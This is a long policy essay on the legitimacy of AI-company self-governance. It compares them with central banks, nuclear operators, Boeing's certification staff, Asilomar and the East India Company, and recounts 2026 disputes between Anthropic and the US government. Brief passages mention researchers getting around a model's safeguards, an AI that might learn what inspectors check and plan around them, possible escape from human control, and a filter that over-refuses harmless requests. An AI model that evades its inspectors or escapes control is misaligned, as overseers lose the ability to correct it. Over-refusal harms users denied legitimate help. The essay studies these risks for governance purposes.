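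This is a good argument for shielding someone from short-term politics, but a company that sells AI is an odd choice for that role. It faces much the same temptation as Nixon, because it earns revenue from a new model at once, while the harm may come later and fall on others. Anthropic promised to pause, then withdrew the promise once keeping it looked expensive, which is almost a textbook case of time inconsistency. On Tucker's reasoning, Anthropic needs an independent body to hold it to such promises, just as governments need a central bank to hold them to theirs. In that arrangement, the company is more like a commercial bank than the central bank.

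Technical difficulty doesn't support the comparison either, because, as Tucker argued, experts can advise without making the final decision. The US and British governments already employ people who test frontier models, and the companies' own staff could testify to a legislature or a regulator.

Central bankers and AI company leaders also differ in how far they can profit personally from their decisions. In 2021 the presidents of two of the Fed's regional banks, in Dallas and Boston, left after criticism of their personal investment trades, although nobody had shown that the trades influenced their votes on interest rates. At Anthropic, the founders who decide when to release a model own shares in the company that will sell it. They may still decide well, but a well-designed central bank would not give its officials a similar financial stake in their decisions.

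Even a public agency could not take over everything the companies now decide. Hardly anyone wants an engineered epidemic, so independent experts could enforce a legal limit on that risk. People disagree far more about which political views a chatbot should express, how quickly AI should replace workers, or how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about some of these questions. Under Tucker's conditions, those choices belong to elected politicians, if they belong to any public body.

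### Measuring a disaster that has not happened

A limit on catastrophic risk would be much harder to check than an inflation target. Suppose the law allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator kept to that limit, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99%, and if the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 90%. The legislature would therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about whether the regulator had kept to the limit, whereas inflation figures come out every month.

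Banking crises are also rare, so Tucker proposes a standard that supervisors can test in advance. Politicians would decide how severe a shock the banking system must survive, and officials would hold banks to that standard. An AI law could similarly require a model's safeguards to withstand a skilled team that spends a set amount of time and money trying to break them. Legislators could then see whether a company had passed, though the test would not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

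Someone outside the company still has to understand the results. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators can supervise central bankers because, with help from staff economists, they can see whether inflation is on target, question the people responsible and replace them. He fears that all these checks would fail together if a superintelligent system held the power and nobody could follow its reasoning. He distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy, as in 2016, when Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a program that predicted reoffending even though its maker kept the method as a trade secret.

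Much of what outsiders can't judge about AI companies today is secret in this ordinary sense. METR's staff understood the evidence that Anthropic removed from their October assessment, and a law could have required its release to a regulator or a committee of legislators. Nobody yet has a settled way to test whether a model would try to escape human control, so that question is closer to the problem Rost fears.

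The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start out much like the old GMC, run by the profession, but no act of Parliament or Congress would back it. It would need the companies' engineers, as the GMC's tribunals need doctors. British doctors kept their places on those tribunals after they lost their majority on the council, so the authority could use the engineers' knowledge without giving their employers control.

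## What self-policing industries and scientists show

British doctors policed one another under an Act of Parliament, but American nuclear operators began to do so without any law requiring it. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the utilities operating the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. INPO is probably the best example of a dangerous industry setting strict limits for itself, and so the most encouraging one for AI companies.

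### Nuclear operators

INPO's leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, why they had founded their organization. One explained that before the accident, the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". The accident also taught the utilities that one company's mistake could ruin them all, because frightened voters would not distinguish a well-run reactor from a badly run one. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of nuclear safety after the accident, takes its title from every utility's dependence on the worst operator in the country.

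Companies that are harmed by each other's failures have a reason to correct each other, but also to keep each other's secrets. Trout (2025) recalls in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. When the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. Some were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one they were inspecting. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up their findings. INPO paid its own staff as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who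 knew as much as those they inspected.

INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately.

Plants with good grades also paid less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and expected its customers to belong to INPO. It is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it insures, so careful operators help pay for careless ones' accidents. Trout thinks this gives mutuals more reason to prevent accidents than ordinary insurers have, and suggests requiring AI companies to join a similar mutual. But he estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, far less than the damage from an engineered epidemic.

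No American reactor has melted down since 1979, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Even together, they did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

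### The operators who slept

INPO's most famous success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the National Commission, INPO's concerns about the plant prompted the NRC to shut it down, but documents from the time describe a smaller role for INPO.

Austin (1988), writing to the NRC for Philadelphia Electric, enclosed a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, describing INPO's dealings with the plant. INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and warned the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent inspectors back. In late 1986 the grade improved to a 4. The reactors kept running throughout, apart from routine shutdowns, because INPO had no power to stop them.

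Around then the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep on duty and told the company's managers, without result, and then told the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. For at least five months, operators had at times slept on duty, and their managers either knew or should have known. The company's own interviews, which INPO had to press hard to see, included reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

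INPO did its most effective work after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric wanted to blame the operators, but Pate told its directors in a letter that senior management was at fault and called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, after a shutdown that had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

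INPO saw the trouble more than two years before the shutdown but could not end it. The NRC ended it within a week, but only after six contractors tipped it off. Pate's letter carried so much weight because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic have the kind of access INPO's inspectors have, but no agency with the NRC's powers backs them.

### When the regulator steps back

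This arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups, many of them from Silicon Valley, are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for the NRC to inspect less.

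The NRC has also lost some of its independence. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a commissioner who had spoken up for it. ProPublica quotes an administration official telling a meeting to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Today's operators may be as careful as Nieh says, but they built their good record under a regulator that could close them down, so it doesn't show what they would do without that threat.

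AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO even with a strong regulator. Most nuclear utilities don't compete for the same customers, so they can show each other their mistakes. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see secrets worth billions. Safety also quickly saves a power station money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Trout sees a similar incentive for AI companies to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because customers notice them. He doubts that this incentive extends to preventing rare catastrophes, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

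The oil industry shows what can happen without a strong regulator or an independent inspector. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling, and the government adopted many of them as regulations, but the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. An industry representative told the National Commission investigating the disaster that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already manage.

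Many of the same companies drilled in European waters under stricter regulators. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters. Differences in geography or reporting might explain some of that gap, but differences in the companies' motives or skill can hardly explain it.

### Boeing's staff as the government's inspectors

An aircraft needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. By the 2010s, Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 of them.

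For decades this seemed to work. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to about four or five by 1991, although flights had increased at least tenfold. In 2011 the National Commission recommended the arrangement as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts".

Boeing was then about to launch the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines that could tip its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading made the software force the nose down again and again. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

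The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the plane's crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It traces the FAA's failure to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that investigators found FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

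Democratic staff wrote that report. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation was less critical, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process and that the process was effective overall. The two findings can be reconciled, because the House investigators accepted that Boeing and the FAA considered the aircraft compliant. They argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, something was wrong with the rules.

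Boeing was under commercial pressure because Airbus's A320neo was winning orders. The House report found several cases in which production goals had endangered passengers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new about the plane. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

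Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The larger failure could have happened without any dishonesty. Boeing had some of the best aircraft engineers in the world, but the people who knew most about the MAX worked for a company that would lose money if they raised a problem.

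Delegation was only part of the FAA's failure. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it. Congress also set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. The White House accord on AI also relies on internal teams, but they will check their employers' models without acting for a regulator.

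### The biologists who stopped

Scientists have sometimes limited their own work before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others asked biologists everywhere, in a published letter, to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, nearly all of them did.

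About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the group deferred the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, based rules on these precautions for everyone who received its money. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

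Rosenbacke and colleagues include Asilomar among their examples and conclude that the rules mattered more than the pause. The pause still mattered because it made the scientists write rules before they could go back to work. The scientists also had mixed motives. On the last evening of the conference, lawyers warned them that they could be liable for accidents, which made strict rules more attractive.

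Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their research but called their effort inadequate. He said in 1975 that they alone had decided to stop it and to start it again, so they were making public policy, "and they were making it in private". This was slightly unfair, since 16 journalists attended, but they could only report what they heard, and the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Biologists' ability to judge whether a bacterium could survive in a sewer gave them no special standing to decide which risks the people living near their laboratories should accept.

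Some of those people soon asked for a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Ordinary citizens could evidently follow the technical arguments, and they did not ban research simply because it frightened them.

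A pause was easier for biologists in 1974 than it would be for AI companies now. Few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was selling the results, and the NIH, a public agency, paid for much of the work. It could enforce its rules by withholding grants, without a new law. No public body has the same hold over Anthropic or OpenAI through funding.

### The atomic scientists

Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb went further and asked for public control of the technology itself. In June 1945, seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government a report on the nearly finished weapon. The Franck Report warned that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an agreement to control it much harder to reach. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert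 or on a barren island.

Four other scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised. The government used the bomb on two Japanese cities that August. The two groups of scientists disagreed about what to do, but neither claimed the right to decide.

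After the war, the army backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy under strict secrecy. Oppenheimer supported it at first, but hundreds of younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave control to a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It also barred private companies from owning the material for a bomb, regardless of their expertise.

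Oppenheimer also helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946. The report argued that inspectors alone could never stop rival countries from cheating. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer uses to each country. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would then be a warning sign. The United States presented a tougher version to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

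Many of the physicists who knew most about the bomb therefore asked for others to govern it. This was easier for them than it is for today's AI executives, because they worked for the government and had no financial stake in the bomb. Amodei has asked for public control while leading a company that could lose a great deal from it. In one way this is more impressive, but his company also writes its own rules in the meantime, which the physicists did not do.

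Civilian control did not make nuclear technology safe. The new Atomic Energy Commission oversaw bomb tests that exposed people downwind to fallout. From 1954 it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### The East India Company

Like Chesterman, Stanger (2026) compares AI companies with the East India Company, and adds in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that the Company collected taxes and ran courts in India before the British government took over. The comparison partly fits, because a trading firm took on public functions faster than Parliament could respond, and the people affected had no say in how it carried them out. In 1770, five years after the Company gained the right to tax Bengal, a famine killed a vast number of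 people there while it went on collecting revenue. Stanger's point that the structure matters "regardless of the intentions of the people running it" would have applied even to a kinder company. But AI companies lack the Company's power to coerce people, and most of their users came to them by choice. The Company also had more legal authorisation than Anthropic does, because it held a royal charter. Indians still had no vote after the Crown replaced it in 1858.

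### The cases side by side

| Case | Who granted the power? | How narrow is the purpose? | Can outsiders measure success? | Who can punish or remove the experts? | Who bears the harm? | How did it go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks | The legislature | Stable prices, sometimes more | Easily for inflation | Legislators and those who choose successors | Workers, savers, borrowers | Mostly well on inflation |
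| British doctors before the reforms | Parliament | Registering and disciplining doctors | Poorly | Mainly other doctors | Patients | Badly enough to need reform |
| Nuclear operators | The industry, under a public licence | Running plants safely | Fairly well, though grades are private | Other utilities; the NRC can close a plant | Workers, neighbours, other utilities | Well since 1979 |
| Offshore oil standards | The industry; the government adopted them | Safety, mixed with lobbying | Fairly well, from deaths and spills | A weak regulator | Rig workers, coastal towns | Badly |
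| Boeing's certifying staff | Congress, through the FAA | Checking aircraft against rules | Well, but often too late | Boeing's managers and a deferential FAA | Passengers and crew | Well for decades, then 346 deaths |
| Asilomar biologists | Themselves, then the NIH | One kind of experiment | Poorly at first | The NIH, by withholding grants | Laboratory staff and neighbours | Well |
| Atomic scientists | The government | Building a weapon | Easily for the weapon, poorly for safety | The government | People everywhere | Civilian control at home, an arms race abroad |
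| East India Company | The Crown, by charter | Trade, later government | Easily for profit, poorly for welfare | Shareholders, later Parliament | Indians without a vote | Disastrously |
| Frontier AI companies | Nobody | Whatever each company chooses | Fairly well for abilities, poorly for safety | Mainly founders, directors and investors | People anywhere | Too early to say |

Groups with a legal grant of power don't necessarily get better results than groups without one. British doctors, Boeing and the East India Company all had a grant and did badly, while INPO and the Asilomar biologists started without one and did better. A grant still affects whether a group's power is legitimate, but it doesn't make the experts careful.

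In the cases that went well, the experts had a narrow purpose, and an outside body that didn't depend on them for its survival could stop them or cut off their money. Frequent measurements also helped. Inflation figures and emergency shutdowns give warning long before a disaster, whereas the 737 MAX's flaw showed up in crashes. Frontier AI companies lack a narrow purpose, a good measure of safety and, for the most part, an outside body with that power and independence.

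This pattern deserves only modest confidence. It is easy to call a regulator weak after a disaster and much harder before one, as the National Commission's praise for the FAA shows. There are also few cases, and people choose them because they are famous or make a point. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, two industries where they think voluntary bodies were key to improving safety. Because the study starts from successes, it cannot show how often such bodies fail. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear field, which gets far more attention than offshore drilling.

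Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of checking power, but they call them illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. They also point out where the comparisons fail. An AI system, unlike a reactor, might learn what its inspectors check and plan around it. A fairer test of self-policing would list the industries that have tried it, and only then look at how each turned out.

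## Would governments hold this power more legitimately?

American nuclear operators policed themselves well under a regulator that could shut them down, but that doesn't establish that governments should take over the decisions AI companies now make. Even if the companies have no right to make those decisions, a particular government may not have that right either. Voters elect a US president to use the powers that the Constitution and Congress have given the office, and Congress has not passed a law that lets anyone license AI models.

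"Public control" of AI can mean general law, case-by-case permission or state ownership. Under general law, a legislature writes rules for every company and the courts enforce them. Elected representatives debate the rules in public, and the rules apply even to companies the president likes. Anyone can check officials' actions against the law. The weakness of general law is competence, because AI changes every few months and a statute may be out of date before it takes effect.

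Under case-by-case permission, officials decide whether to allow each model. They can act quickly and may know more than legislators. If a statute specifies what they must test and lets companies appeal, as with new drugs, the legislature has authorised their power. Without such a statute, they can more easily punish a critic or help a friend, and outsiders may never find out.

State ownership means a government builds frontier AI itself or takes over the companies that do. Altman has written that "it might be better" if building AGI were a government project, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. The article argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and so has a legitimacy that a company cannot have. A parliament could authorise such a project. But the state would need the same engineers as the companies, and it would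 inspect its own work. Congress took 20 years to end that conflict of interest in nuclear power. The state would also have the most opportunity to abuse its power, because it would control the best AI as well as the army and the police.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models the government was already using on its classified networks, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

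In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in mass domestic surveillance and in autonomous weapons. He considered such surveillance incompatible with democracy. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable for them. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers.

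Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising military operations. He said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering troops and ordered the federal government to stop working with it, according to Fortune (2026). In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Amodei said was meant for foreign adversaries.

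The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority saw no retaliation and thought the Pentagon had reason to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic was considering an appeal to the full court.

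### Was Anthropic checking power or usurping it?

Critics who say Anthropic usurped power point out that voters elect the president and Congress to decide how to defend the country, and that soldiers carry out lawful policies they dislike. Amodei argued that some surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up". He may be right, but deciding when a law is out of date is Congress's job. If every company able to train a frontier model imposed the same condition, together they would have a veto over public policy. Another executive could likewise refuse to supply a government elected by the people who cheered Amodei's refusal.

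On the other hand, Anthropic didn't command anyone. It declined to sell a service, said so openly, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. Winning an election doesn't entitle a president to any particular company's help, and "lawful" often means whatever the government's lawyers think is lawful until a court disagrees. Autonomous weapons would also replace soldiers who can refuse an order.

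Anthropic's refusal looks more like a check on government power than a usurpation of it, mainly because the Pentagon could use another supplier. That judgement would change if Anthropic had no rivals, or if it had hidden the limits inside the model, as it did in June with researchers who were building AI. The government also went further than changing suppliers when it tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

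Even so, nobody authorised Anthropic to choose which limits to defend. Its rule on surveillance protects people in the United States, while Amodei supports lawful intelligence work abroad. The Strategist notes that OpenAI claimed to have obtained the same safeguards the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. If that is true, the dispute may have been about who sets the limits as much as the limits themselves.

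### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully.

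Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

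Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Unnamed officials said the company had not taken their concerns seriously, even though they had told it this release would be the first test of the new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

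Anthropic says the method exposed nothing special. In its tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

If officials believed that criminals could use Fable 5 to break into banks, they were right to act quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical but accepts that another administration might have done the same. But the government and the company contradict each other about what the method could do, and the public has mostly had to choose between believing anonymous officials and believing a company defending its product.

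The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Answering a question over the internet also may not count as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, considered the government's authority plausible.

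On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a wide release in July. It reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law. He imagines officials granting early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework. The government has a good reason to hide the details of its tests, because developers could train models to pass them,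 but much less reason to hide who decides or how a company can appeal.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order "the worst version" of licensing, because it followed no agreed test and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for intermediate remedies. For example, officials might require a company to block one kind of request while they investigate.

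### Threats against slowing down

Case-by-case power can also push companies to be less careful. Shortly before Trump signed the White House accord with six executives, he threatened frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, as Austin recounts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had quietly begun an inquiry into AI's possible harms to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and made the inquiry public the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages relations with the companies he was investigating.

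The government has reasons for this position. An FTC official said that America must win the race to superintelligence, and Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of China. Under competition law, agreements between rivals to hold back products are suspect because they usually hurt customers. Safety campaigners might also welcome an inquiry into harm to consumers. Austin objects that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and keep the threat of prosecution for a slowdown it opposes.

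These threats are the best evidence for trusting the companies instead. Someone who cares only about results might reasonably prefer a cautious company to a president who threatens it for being cautious. But that is an argument against how one administration uses its discretion, which a statute could limit.

Competence is a problem too. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, Kornbluh writes, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Congress could fix this with more money, but it would find it harder to make a regulator independent, because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. This makes Tucker's model of experts whom no single politician can control harder to adopt in the United States than when he proposed it.

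### Who can stop a release by law?

Several American states and the European Union already have general laws on frontier AI. The state laws mostly require transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the federal proposals in December.

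| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No official |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No official |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No official |
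| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | The European Commission, within the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before release | The same kind of regulator |
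| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties | The same kind of regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law, the RAISE Act, left this out. A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue because the law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such laws mainly give the public, journalists and courts information they can use.

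The European law is stronger. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission does not license models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on sale before it acted.

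A federal law that let officials block models would improve on the events of June only if it also limited those officials. All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, disclosed and open to challenge in court, with Congress able to overturn it. Kornbluh would add firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect if officials miss them. She also describes a proposal, in a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Washington would then share the power with California, unless Congress overrode state law. Pillsbury mentions a draft bill from June that would have temporarily overridden some state law.

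The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It prefers voluntary testing a few weeks before release. "Inevitably" is too strong, since drug regulators have held this kind of power for decades without presidents routinely using it against their enemies. But the June order was issued under a voluntary system, so avoiding a licensing law did not protect Anthropic from political power. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the executive order also sets up a benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would need. Congress could adopt the benchmark and add the missing rights of appeal.

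### What Americans tell pollsters

Many Americans want tighter control. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slowly". In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Austin, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In another Quinnipiac result, from September, 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction.

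These answers are only indirect evidence of perceived legitimacy, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still trust Anthropic more than Congress. The wording is also ambiguous. "Independent safety standards" could come from a federal agency or from the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, and a respondent might support one and reject the other.

Polls don't authorise anyone, because respondents answer in seconds without having to choose between actual bills or accept responsibility for the result, and no procedure turns their answers into a decision. If 86% support were a mandate, a president could claim it for the secret framework as easily as a senator could for the MONITOR Act. But the figures make it harder for an executive to say that the public has accepted the risks, or for an official to say that voters want speed above all.

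### People who elect neither the companies nor Congress

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. They share the risk of an epidemic or a cyberattack, but they don't vote for Anthropic's directors or for the officials who might stop those directors. The June order targeted people outside the United States and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Writing in India, Kohli (2026) said in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model businesses had built their work on had disappeared overnight, and concluded that countries need their own AI. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt cybersecurity defenders. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern and disagreed with those who saw a deliberate "kill switch" against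 allies.

Christakis is probably right about the motive, since the order cut off Americans too. But Pettit's argument about companies applies equally to governments. A hospital in Lyon that depends on an American model is subject to a power it cannot control, even if the US government never intends to harm it. Sovereign AI would reduce that dependence, though it would not protect India from an epidemic engineered with another country's model.

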